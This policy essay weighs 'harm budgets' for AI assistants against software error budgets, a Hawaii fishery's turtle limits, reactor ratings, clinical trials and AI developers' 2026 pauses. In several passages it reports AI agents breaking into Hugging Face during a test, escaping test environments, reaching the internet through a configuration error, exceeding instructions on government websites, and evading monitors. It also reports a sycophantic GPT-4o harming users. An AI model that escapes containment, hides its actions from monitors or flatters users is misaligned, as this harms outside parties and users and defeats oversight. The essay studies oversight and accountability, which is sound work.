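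Sampling can't support a limit for each person. Reviewers read only one conversation in a thousand, so if someone has 28 harmful conversations, the chance that reviewers will read any of them is less than 3%. To enforce a personal limit, the developer would need a classifier that checks every conversation, though it would make errors, and a record that links each user's conversations over time. Some users would reasonably object to such a record, and it would miss those who use temporary chats. A complaint button would intrude less, but it would miss people who don't realize that the assistant is harming them, which is likely when the fault is a tendency to agree with them.

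## Whether limits hold when stopping is costly

A developer with a sound harm budget policy still has to follow it when stopping means losing money or falling behind a competitor. Software companies have used error budgets long enough to show whether people follow such policies under that pressure, but hardly anyone has collected the evidence.

### What software teams do after missing an objective

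The survey by McCoy and Forsgren comes closest to measuring whether limits hold when stopping is costly. It received 572 responses from professionals with an interest in software development and operations, and 46% of them used SLOs. Of those who did, 90% took some action when a service missed its objective. The most common answer, at 73%, was non-disciplinary action inside the company, and 55% chose only that answer. The survey doesn't specify what the action was, so it could have been anything from a single meeting to a month without releases.

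Only 12% of those with SLOs, or about 30 people, reviewed their objectives after exceeding an error budget. That figure doesn't measure enforcement either, because a team can freeze its releases without reviewing the objective, or review the objective and then loosen it. Another 12% set their strictest objective at 100%, which leaves no budget to enforce.

The answers are also rough. Respondents described their own workplaces, and some of the numbers conflict. Although 46% said they used SLOs, only 34% picked SLOs from a list of practices they used in their work. When asked how often their services met their objectives, 80% answered often or almost always and 35% answered sometimes, which adds up to 115%.

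A newer survey, Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), received 418 responses in July and August 2025. Of the respondents, 24% said their teams used SLOs, error budgets or similar targets to detect or reduce slow performance, compared with 67% who used dashboards or alerts. Catchpoint asked only about slow performance, so the result doesn't show that use has fallen from 46%. Catchpoint sells monitoring services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

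Neither survey reports how often companies override a release freeze, and no published study seems to have measured it. The postmortems that Hilton and colleagues want after every override would provide this data if companies published them.

### Schlumberger and Evernote

One of McCoy and Forsgren's two case studies is of Schlumberger, an oil industry technology supplier that began using SLOs in 2018 when it moved its software to the cloud. If a service misses its objective and has used up, or nearly used up, its error budget, the team releases only reliability fixes for 30 days. This rule is firmer than Thurgood's, which sets no minimum length for a freeze. But the case study gives no example of a freeze, and 18 months into the program the company's product managers were still getting used to error budgets. Schlumberger's strictest objective was 99.55%, which allows more than three hours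 of downtime a month, so its teams may not often have had to choose whether to stop releasing features.

The case study does show a measurement changing a company's priorities. Customers testing one product could upload a file successfully only 20% to 30% of the time. The developers already knew about the problem from sitting with customers, but the company assigned people to fix it once the reliability engineers had measured it.

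Evernote, which makes a note-taking app, had a similar experience. A central database failed about every six months, and the lead engineer spent hours restoring the service each time. One outage used 600% of the 30-day budget. With an objective of 99.95%, the budget was about 22 minutes, so the outage was equivalent to more than two hours of complete downtime. The engineer used the budget reports to persuade executives to pay for a redesign, and the fault didn't recur in the following quarter. The account doesn't mention a release freeze, so we can't tell whether Evernote would have stopped a launch it badly wanted.

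Evernote's first indicator could also miss major outages. It relied on a program that tested the service every minute and took at least 75 seconds to register a failure. A database that kept failing briefly and recovering could therefore disrupt users badly without using any of the error budget. Evernote later switched to counting real users' requests.

Google calls a service level objective (SLO) that nobody knows how to use in decisions "an SLO without teeth". A column published by USENIX warns that SLOs can become "reliability theater". The risk is greatest when executives impose them to hold teams accountable and the teams look at them only before a presentation, to check that the graphs look good. The column advises companies to decide what will happen after a missed SLO before they adopt any, but it offers no data on how common the problem is. In *Notes on Service Level Objectives*,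 ericmustin raises the same suspicion after informal conversations in which hardly anyone seemed to find SLOs very useful.

Experience with software shows that error budgets can secure resources for repairs, but it is weak evidence on whether they stop launches that a company is determined to make. Better evidence comes from industries where a limit on harm can shut down the activity.

### A fishery that closes at a set number of turtles

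Hawaii's swordfish boats set long lines of baited hooks at shallow depths in the North Pacific. The hooks sometimes catch loggerhead and leatherback turtles, which the Endangered Species Act protects. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) may allow the fleet to catch some turtles by accident if it first concludes, in a document called a biological opinion, that the fishing is unlikely to jeopardize the species. The agency counts an "interaction" whenever fishing gear hooks or entangles a turtle.

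After a court closed the fishery for several years, NMFS reopened it in 2004 with annual limits of 16 interactions with leatherbacks and 17 with loggerheads. If the fleet reached either limit, NMFS would close the fishery for the rest of the calendar year. The fleet reached the loggerhead limit in 2006 and the leatherback limit in 2011, and the agency closed the fishery both times, according to NMFS's *Western Pacific Pelagic Fisheries; Revised Limits on Sea Turtle Interactions* (2012).

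The count is unusually reliable because an official observer sails on every trip. The captain must also record each interaction in a logbook, so the agency can compare two accounts. This is manageable with 25 to 30 active vessels.

The agency can also act on the count quickly. The rules originally required seven days' notice before a closure took effect, during which the boats could have kept catching turtles. NMFS suspended the notice requirement and, in the 2006 closure, reached each vessel through its observer's satellite phone. The fleet stopped without exceeding the limit, and NMFS then removed the requirement permanently. In 2011 it reached every owner and captain within several hours. By comparison, the developer of the hypothetical assistant needed two days to confirm a fault and act on it.

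Interactions are easier to count than deaths. From 2004 to 2012, observers saw no turtle die in the fishery, but NMFS estimated that 22% of the leatherbacks and 18.6% of the loggerheads would die afterward from their injuries. Seventeen interactions with loggerheads would therefore cause about three deaths, and observers would probably see none of them. By limiting interactions, NMFS controls a precursor to these deaths that it can count the same day.

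The fleet catches fewer turtles mainly because its boats have had to use large circle hooks and fish bait since 2004. With those hooks and bait, the rate of interactions fell by about 83% for leatherbacks and 90% for loggerheads compared with 1994 to 2002. The limits have a smaller role, which is to cap the harm that the hooks and bait don't prevent.

### How the limits moved

NMFS closed the fishery every time the fleet reached a limit in force. The dispute was over what the limits should be.

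| Change | Leatherback limit | Loggerhead limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reopening, 2004 | 16 | 17 |
| NMFS rule, 2010 | 16 | 46 |
| Court order | 16 | 17 |
| NMFS rule, 2012 | 26 | 34 |
| Court settlement, from 2019 | 26 | 17 |
| NMFS rule, 2020 | 16 | None for the fleet |

The 2004 limits included a cap of 2,120 sets a year, where a set is one deployment of a line. In 2010, NMFS removed the cap so that the fleet could catch more swordfish, and raised the loggerhead limit from 17 to 46. It described the new limits as the number of interactions it expected, which was not the most that the species could bear. Three environmental groups sued, and a court ordered NMFS to restore the old loggerhead limit, according to the agency's *Western Pacific Pelagic Fisheries*.

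In 2012 the agency raised both limits. It multiplied the average number of interactions per set that observers had recorded since 2004 by 5,500 sets, the most fishing it expected. This gave 26 leatherbacks and 34 loggerheads. The loggerhead limit fell from 8.0 to 6.2 per 1,000 sets, but the total number of loggerheads that the fleet could hook doubled.

McCoy and Forsgren advise against basing a software service's objective on its current performance, because the company then adopts its present habits as its goal. A limit derived from past performance, like the fishery's, has the same weakness. The fishery's limit could also be too loose until the fleet grew. If the boats made 2,750 sets in a year, half the expected maximum, they would hook about 17 loggerheads at the average rate, and they could hook twice that many before NMFS had to stop them.

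The next reversal came in December 2017, when a federal appeals court upheld the agency's opinion on leatherbacks but found its conclusion about loggerheads "arbitrary and capricious". Under a settlement in May 2018, the court ordered the fishery closed for the rest of the year, according to NMFS's *Pacific Island Fisheries Closure of the 2018 Hawaii Shallow Set Longline Fishery* (2018). The court also returned the loggerhead limit to 17 from January 2019. The fleet reached that limit within three months, and NMFS's *Pacific Island Fisheries; Closure of the 2019 Hawaii Shallow-Set Pelagic Longline Fishery* (2019) announced another closure in March.

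NMFS abolished the loggerhead limit for the fleet the following year. In *Pacific Island Fisheries; Sea Turtle Limits in the Hawaii Shallow-Set Longline Fishery* (2020), the agency said that conserving the species did not require the limit at that time. It also wanted to secure a year-round supply of swordfish. The same rule reduced the leatherback limit to 16, below the 21 interactions a year that the agency's biological opinion had considered acceptable, so not all the revisions favored the fleet.

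The agency replaced the loggerhead limit with limits for each trip. A boat that hooks five loggerheads or two leatherbacks must stop fishing, return to port and wait five days before setting shallow lines again. If it reaches a limit twice in a year, it can't use shallow lines for the rest of that year.

There is a good argument for trip limits. In 2018, 16% of trips accounted for 58% of the interactions with loggerheads. Under a fleet-wide limit, a careless captain can close the fishery for everyone, so a careful one gains little by moving away from turtles if the other boats stay. A trip limit puts the cost on the boat that hooks the turtles. The grounds may be several days from port, so cutting a trip short can turn a profit into a loss. The agency's scientists estimated that a limit of five per trip would have reduced interactions with loggerheads by 30% in 2018, even if no captain had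 changed his behavior.

But trip limits don't cap the total. If 25 boats each made four trips and hooked four loggerheads on every trip, they would hook 400 without any boat reaching its limit. That is an extreme case, and the fleet would have exceeded the number of loggerheads the biological opinion allowed for long before that. But exceeding that number requires NMFS to start a new review and doesn't automatically close the fishery. A harm budget with limits for each user but none for the whole service would have the same gap.

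These changes show that when a limit is hard to ignore, people try to change it. The rule required NMFS to close the fishery in 2006, 2011 and 2019, so people who wanted more fishing or fewer dead turtles fought over the next limit instead. That is still an improvement on Google's workbook, under which the parties can reopen an error-budget policy after the budget has run out. To raise a turtle limit, NMFS had to publish its reasoning, answer public comments and be ready to defend the decision in court.

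In public comments, critics of the 2020 rule objected to one of the methods in the biological opinion. NMFS conceded that it had misapplied the method and made a mathematical error, but maintained that its conclusion didn't depend on that analysis.

Review inside the agency was a weaker safeguard. NMFS must both protect turtles and let the fleet catch as much swordfish as is sustainable. Its fisheries division consulted its protected species division on the 2012 limits, and an appeals court later rejected part of the resulting opinion. An AI company's safety team would be in a similar position when reviewing a product team's harm budget, but outsiders might have no right to challenge the outcome.

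### Harm that moves elsewhere

Closing the Hawaii fishery protects turtles from Hawaii's boats, but it could harm more turtles than it saves if American buyers replace Hawaiian swordfish with imports from foreign fleets. NMFS argued in 2012 that most sea turtle interactions happen in foreign fisheries without comparable protections.

Judging by the gear figures, this could easily happen. If a foreign fleet fished as Hawaii's did before 2004, when the rate of interactions with loggerheads was ten times as high, it would have to replace only 10% of the fishing lost in Hawaii to hook as many loggerheads as the closure spared. For leatherbacks, it would have to replace about 17%.

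This calculation assumes the worst about foreign fleets. NMFS also reports that other countries have adopted some of Hawaii's protective measures, partly because of American efforts, and the rate will be lower where they have. How much fishing moves depends on how buyers respond. One commenter wanted the agency to restrict imports from less careful fleets. That would address the problem more directly than keeping the Hawaii fishery open, but NMFS considered it outside the scope of its rule.

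An AI developer could make the same argument against switching off a faulty assistant, since users might move to a competitor's product that harms more of them. The developer might be right, but any company that would rather not stop can make this argument. A developer that relies on it should therefore have to show where its users would go and how much harm they would face there.

### Reactors and clinical trials

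A limit can be enforced without stopping completely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rates reactors on several performance indicators, including how often they shut down unexpectedly, and gives each result a color from green (best) through white and yellow to red (worst). The owners report the figures and the commission's inspectors check them. Worse ratings bring more inspections, and in the worst cases the commission can order a plant to stop operating. Like a burn-rate alert, this system lets the regulator respond to a decline before it becomes serious.

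However, shutting down is often the safe response to a fault, and an operator may hesitate to do it if unplanned shutdowns count against the rating. A harm budget that counted rollbacks as failures would likewise discourage engineers from rolling back, so the budget should instead count the harm that made the rollback necessary.

Clinical trials are closer to the problem of a faulty proxy. In many large trials, a committee of independent experts periodically reviews the results and can recommend ending the trial early if patients are being harmed. The sponsor and the doctors treating the patients can't see which treatment is doing better. The committee needs a stopping rule that accounts for repeated checks, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a treatment has no effect and the committee tests for significance at the usual 5% level at five evenly spaced points, it has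 about a 14% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at least once.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, shows why the committee has to look at the outcome that matters and not just a proxy for it. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors had been prescribing drugs that suppress those beats. The trial compared such drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs were known to suppress. The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs early because more patients were dying on them than on the placebo. Since the drugs did suppress irregular beats, the investigators would have had no reason to stop if the trial had measured only heartbeats.

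The placebo group also let the investigators separate deaths caused by the drugs from deaths that would have happened anyway. OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress have no comparison group. A developer could create one by keeping a random group of users on the previous version of a model, at least for harms common enough to show up in that group.

### What makes a limit hold

The fishery offers the best evidence that people will enforce a limit when it is costly, and several of its features seem to matter. One is that an interaction with a turtle is a distinct event, and two honest observers would usually agree on whether it had happened. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI disagreed about many of them. A developer relying on such ratings could dispute whether it had reached its limit more easily than a captain with an observer on board could.

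The person counting also gains nothing from a low number. Observers work for the regulator, and a trial's monitoring committee is independent of the company that hopes to sell the drug. In the error budgets that McCoy and Forsgren describe, the company owns the monitoring system and can change what it measures. Evernote changed its indicator to make it more accurate, but a company could also do so to make a bad month look better.

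Legal authority matters because NMFS could close the fishery even if every captain objected, and its law enforcement office investigates violations. A reliability team has authority only as long as the company's executives support it. An AI developer could bind itself more firmly through a contract or license that let an outsider impose the restriction, though the outsider would still need a reliable count.

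When NMFS closes the fishery, it stops the fishing that does the harm. The closure is therefore a precedent for withdrawing a harmful feature or model, but much less of one for a launch freeze.

Even with all these features, the limits did not fully hold. NMFS raised them twice and later removed one, and environmental groups had to sue to reverse the increases. Without groups that had the money and legal standing to sue, the loggerhead limit might have stayed at 46. The agency was also regulating only a few dozen boats. A regulator might find it harder to close a service that hundreds of millions of people use every week, since many of them would object along with the company.

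## What AI developers have promised and when they have stopped

AI developers interrupted their own work several times in 2026, and some interruptions were expensive. Only one clearly followed from a limit the developer had already published, and that limit was on what a model could do, not on how much harm it had done.

### Three kinds of limit

A capability threshold is an ability that would oblige a model's developer to take extra precautions. For instance, a developer might promise to halt work on any model that could break into well-defended computer systems without human help. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals do a given amount of economic damage.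 A harm budget for the same danger would limit the damage that criminals actually do with the system, perhaps to $10 million a quarter.

A developer can test a model for a capability and estimate its risk before release, but it can count harm only afterward. The risk estimate also depends on things outside the model, such as how many criminals would use it and how well their targets can defend themselves. A model can therefore exceed one of the three limits while staying within another. A model that crosses the capability threshold uses none of the harm budget if its developer keeps it away from criminals. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could exhaust a harm budget without any dangerous capability, and the sycophantic GPT-4o did harm without having one.

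Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. If one type of aircraft flew 50 million hours a year, that limit would allow one such failure every 20 years on average. Such failures are too rare to measure directly, so engineers estimate the risk from the design. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death from a single plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

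Koessler and colleagues think AI companies should have risk thresholds because they concern harm itself. A company can state them in the same units for different dangers, such as expected deaths, and setting them in advance makes it harder for the company to later accept whatever risk it estimates. But estimating risks from AI is extremely hard, and a risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend relying on capability thresholds for most decisions and using risk thresholds mainly to help choose them, though they call capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk.

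### What the developers' documents contain

As of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a policy with capability thresholds. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. At the time, Koessler and colleagues found no company that had set clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept.

Since then, the law has begun to require such documents. OpenAI wrote a second one, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the European code, developers are expected to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, using tiers defined mainly by capability. OpenAI has three tiers for cyberattacks. A model reaches the highest if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws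 in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

OpenAI has also moved some way toward a risk threshold. It now estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It treats more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as severe harm, but it doesn't state what probability of such harm would be too high, as a full risk threshold would. OpenAI uses what it calls "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a tier, and it allows for safety margins without giving their size.

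Anthropic, by contrast, has weakened its commitment to stopping. It had once pledged to pause the training of powerful models if it could not make them safe enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026 and relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore releases Anthropic from its pledge in a close race, when stopping is hardest and a pledge matters most.

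None of these documents appears to set a numerical limit on harm that has already occurred. OpenAI comes closest in its governance framework, where it says a serious incident could lead it to reassess whether a model's risks are still acceptable. But a thousand small harms might not prompt that review. The tiers also don't cover a fault like GPT-4o's. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a danger, but it has in mind things like election interference, and it describes its approach to that danger as exploratory.

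OpenAI has one rule that works like an alert on an error budget. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever the model is doing. The rule sets a limit of zero and a response to exceeding it, like taking the contacts app down after one confirmed leak, except that here an unresolved suspicion is enough. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas at the launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o the burden fell on the testers who had doubts. The rule covers training, evaluations and some other internal work with the company's most capable models, but not the public's conversations with ChatGPT.

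### The interruptions of 2026

The table lists the main occasions in 2026 when OpenAI or Anthropic stopped or delayed something for the sake of safety.

| What stopped | When | For how long | Trigger | Limit stated beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a model built for long tasks | Disclosed July 20 | Weeks | The model got around its restrictions | No |
| OpenAI: much of the work on Astra | From August 7 | Less than a month before release | Tests could not rule out a critical cyber capability | Yes |
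| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Announced August 18 | Two weeks | A break-in by its agents, and Astra's test results | In part |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Announced August 31 | Several weeks | Followed security incidents | None known |
| OpenAI: training and tool use by its most capable models | Late September to October 1 | About a week | An agent reached the internet | No |
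| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported September 28 | Indefinite | Poor results in safety tests | None known |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks | No incident | No |

Astra is the best test of whether a developer will obey its own limit. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had committed in that framework to pausing a model's development at this level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI acted before it was sure, which is stricter than an error budget, where engineers wait for failures they can count.

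But OpenAI didn't stop all work on Astra. On August 18, some training and evaluation was continuing because it met the company's new security requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. Whether this kept the promise depends on how strict those requirements were, and OpenAI had been writing them during the same weeks. It released Astra at the start of September.

The two-week pause announced on August 18 had more than one cause. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI cites both that attack and Astra's results as reasons for slowing down, but it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) instead emphasizes a model escaping from its test environment. The Critical threshold might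 explain a pause for Astra, but it doesn't explain one for OpenAI's other models.

OpenAI's first response to the attack had been narrower. It halted research-cluster runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could restart. This was more like switching off a dangerous feature than freezing launches. The halt also acted directly on the source of the harm, since the agents that had broken in were running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

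Reports disagree about why OpenAI paused training in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access that month. The Press Trust of India dated that incident to September 20. Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report, *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, links the pause to agents that had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. It says the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed those cases on a Friday, which would have been September 25. If so, the pause lasted six days. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened.

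The same week, OpenAI gave up its plan to release Astra's successor in October. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI held this model back, unlike GPT-4o, but nobody outside the company knows what test result would have been good enough to release it.

Anthropic's position changed over the summer. In mid-August it said its guardrails prevented the misbehavior that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it disclosed that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later decided to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model,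 but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted that decision.

So developers will stop without a rule that forces them to, and their judgment can catch problems that a rule would miss, such as a model getting around its restrictions in a way nobody had planned for. But when developers rely on judgment, there is no record of the times they should have stopped and didn't, because there was no limit to exceed. The Hawaii fishery reached three limits and closed all three times. The only comparable case for AI developers is Astra, in which one threshold was reached and a partial halt followed. The other rows in the table are all occasions when somebody chose to stop.

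These interruptions were responses to what agents had done to outside computer systems or what a new model might do, not to harm that a released chatbot was doing to its ordinary users. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o is still the closest precedent for acting on an exhausted harm budget, but OpenAI had set no limit for sycophancy at the time.

### Deciding when to start again

An error-budget policy states in advance when releases can resume, but it bases this on a count of past failures, which can't show whether the repair worked. AI developers look for evidence of whether a repair worked, but they don't say in advance how much evidence would be enough.

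OpenAI, for example, paused access to its restricted model, built new evaluations from what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. To test the monitoring, it replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

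This kind of test is sensible, but OpenAI's description would fit an improvement from 20% caught to 60% as well as one from 90% to 99%. A small set of cases also couldn't have supported a strict standard. To be 95% confident that the safeguards miss fewer than 1% of bad actions, OpenAI would have to replay about 300 of them and catch every one. The result also applied only where the safeguards were switched on, and OpenAI had deliberately left them off in the evaluation during which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

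The other conditions are vaguer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment" (evidence that its models behave as intended), and restarted the run on August 28. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Anthropic will begin pretraining in January if it is satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

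The condition for restarting development after a model reaches the Critical threshold is nearly circular. OpenAI must stop development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it also decides what that standard is, and it had not published one when Astra reached the threshold. A board committee reviews the decision, but even if it followed every step correctly, outsiders would not know what the safeguards had to achieve.

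Researchers haven't filled this gap. Alaga and Schuett have proposed two thresholds, with a stricter one for resuming work than for stopping it, but they don't define what makes a safeguard adequate for each capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the question needs more research. The main exception is security against theft. RAND, a research organization, has defined five levels of protection for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to those levels.

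In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a partial solution. Exame reports that he wants developers to agree on a common ceiling for capability, how to measure it, and what they must demonstrate before exceeding it. For example, they might first have to develop an alternative to monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

One measure Pachocki suggests is a model's error in predicting the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, that error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. He thinks new capabilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones, and he isn't proposing that range as the ceiling. Companies use different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Training after pretraining can also make a model more capable without changing its figure. A company that had reached the ceiling would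 have a strong reason to focus on this later training, so using the measure as a limit would make it less reliable. That is presumably why Pachocki wants to combine several measures.

### What stopping costs

Developers describe their pauses as costly, and some evidence supports this. OpenAI says that securing its research after the Hugging Face attack involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, an expense that continues long after a two-week pause ends. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, says the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

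Amodei made a similar claim for Anthropic the same day. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. He had earlier said that Anthropic probably lost a large part of a several-month lead by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June.

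Tech Trenches' skeptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. The company released new models on November 9, ten days before it began trading on the stock market, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the delay. The post concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the pause. But the broader point is fair. Delaying a training run costs a company future revenue, while withdrawing a product costs it current revenue as well. Except for the Mythos delay and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the 2026 interruptions mostly tested whether developers would give up future revenue, whereas an exhausted harm budget could require them to withdraw a product and lose current revenue too.

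Competition makes either harder. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Fudan University describes a report with a similar conclusion, that a laboratory pausing by itself falls behind without achieving its wider safety aims. This repeats the argument about imported swordfish and has the same limits. If a developer stops because its own agents are breaking into other companies, those break-ins stop whatever its rivals do. The argument is much stronger where the danger is a capability that a rival will soon have too.

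The pressure limits how much developers do voluntarily. Amodei wants the law to require a 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a much more capable model to build its successor, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors and competitors, and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

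Developers could share the burden of a pause by stopping together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he was open to coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement might be difficult. A joint pause would also need a trigger that all the companies could recognize, which is hard to arrange while each relies on its own judgment.

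### Who else could make a developer stop

Outside evaluators have gained some access to the companies. In September, Amodei proposed that each company let evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. By November, Anthropic had started doing this, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the access but thinks it falls short of what the companies promised, because they still have intellectual property to hide.

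In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses that the company had missed. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when The Straits Times reported their findings in October. METR and Redwood can publish what they find, but unlike the fishery's observers, they don't work for a regulator, so OpenAI still decides whether to stop.

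It is difficult to confirm that a pause took place. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. But the post accepts that Anthropic did move something, because the company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing. Those documents are better evidence than the announcement because false statements in them carry legal risk under securities law, which is unrelated to AI safety.

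AI laws mostly require developers to have a framework and disclose it. OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to record its reasons for any material change and publish them within 30 days of the update. Readers may therefore learn why a limit changed only afterward, whereas the fishery's regulator must explain a change beforehand. thezvi adds that Anthropic has written one framework to comply with California's law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, so the limits a regulator can enforce may not be the ones that guide the company.

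Amodei now argues that self-regulation isn't enough. He wants regulators to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could exceed them only if its safety measures had improved to match. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that members of Congress have also been working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

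Such a law would give an agency the authority that evaluators lack, but Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds. Without them, the agency would also have to rely on judgment to decide when to stop a company. His thresholds, like those the companies already have, concern what a model can do. He would address harm already done by having companies report serious incidents and remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Incident reports could provide some of the counts that a harm budget needs. Liability makes a developer pay for harm but does not set a total at which the developer must stop.

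## Who may accept harm on other people's behalf

Even if a law gives someone the power to stop a developer, somebody has to decide how much harm is too much. In ordinary software, the company can reasonably decide. Google says it wants the risk a service takes to match "the risk the business is willing to bear". Its managers ask, among other things, whether the service earns revenue, whether people pay for it and whether its customers are consumers or companies. None of those questions is about people outside the service, but that hardly matters when a failure means that a page doesn't load. The user is inconvenienced and can switch to another service, in which case the company loses a user.

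The people who bear the loss may have no part in negotiating a harm budget, and some aren't users. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A person who loses money to a fraudster may never have used the assistant that wrote the fraudster's messages.

### The case for stating a limit

The main argument for an explicit limit is that developers already tolerate some harm without one. OpenAI kept GPT-5.4 in service although some of its responses broke the company's rules on emotional reliance. If OpenAI had published a limit, critics could have asked whether the model was within it and why it wasn't lower, compared it with a competitor's, and pressed for a lower one the next year. Environmental groups could challenge the fishery's limit of 46 loggerhead turtles in court because the regulator had to publish it and give reasons.

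One argument for making the limit public is that the people at risk can't dispute a number that only the company knows, although it helps managers plan. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates risks from work, favoured openness when it published its account of the risks from nuclear power. It acknowledged the worry that public discussion merely provokes objections, but it thought people ought to have accurate information about important industrial risks and how they are controlled.

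### A budget spent on teenagers

The hypothetical assistant has 280 million conversations every 28 days and a budget of 28,000 harmful ones. Suppose it uses half that budget, with 14,000 harmful conversations, and that teenagers have 2% of all conversations but 11,200 of the harmful ones. Their rate is 20 in 10,000, twenty times the limit, while everyone else's is about 0.1 in 10,000. The developer has met its budget, but there are at least four objections to treating that as enough.

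Teenagers who use the assistant haven't consented to the risk of harm. An adult who keeps using it may be accepting the risk, if the developer has published it. A 14-year-old is less able to do so, and a parent can't agree to a rate of harm that nobody has disclosed. Even if the rate is published, a classmate whom a teenager bullies with the assistant's help hasn't accepted the risk. But nobody could run a railway or a power station if everyone exposed to a risk had to consent to it. Something has to stand in for individual consent, and a product manager's approval seems insufficient.

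The harm is also unequal. A separate limit for teenagers, like the group limits described earlier, would reveal this and require the developer to act, but it wouldn't settle what that limit should be. Giving teenagers and adults the same limit may still be unfair, because the same bad advice may do more damage to a teenager.

Some people would object to trading harm for faster launches at all. If the assistant encourages teenagers to hurt themselves, faster launches for adults don't make up for it, because the benefit goes to the wrong people and is the wrong kind of thing to weigh against the harm. This objection is persuasive for severe harms, which belong in a class with a limit of zero. It is much less persuasive for a wrong answer to a homework question, because a right to be safe from every error would rule out any assistant.

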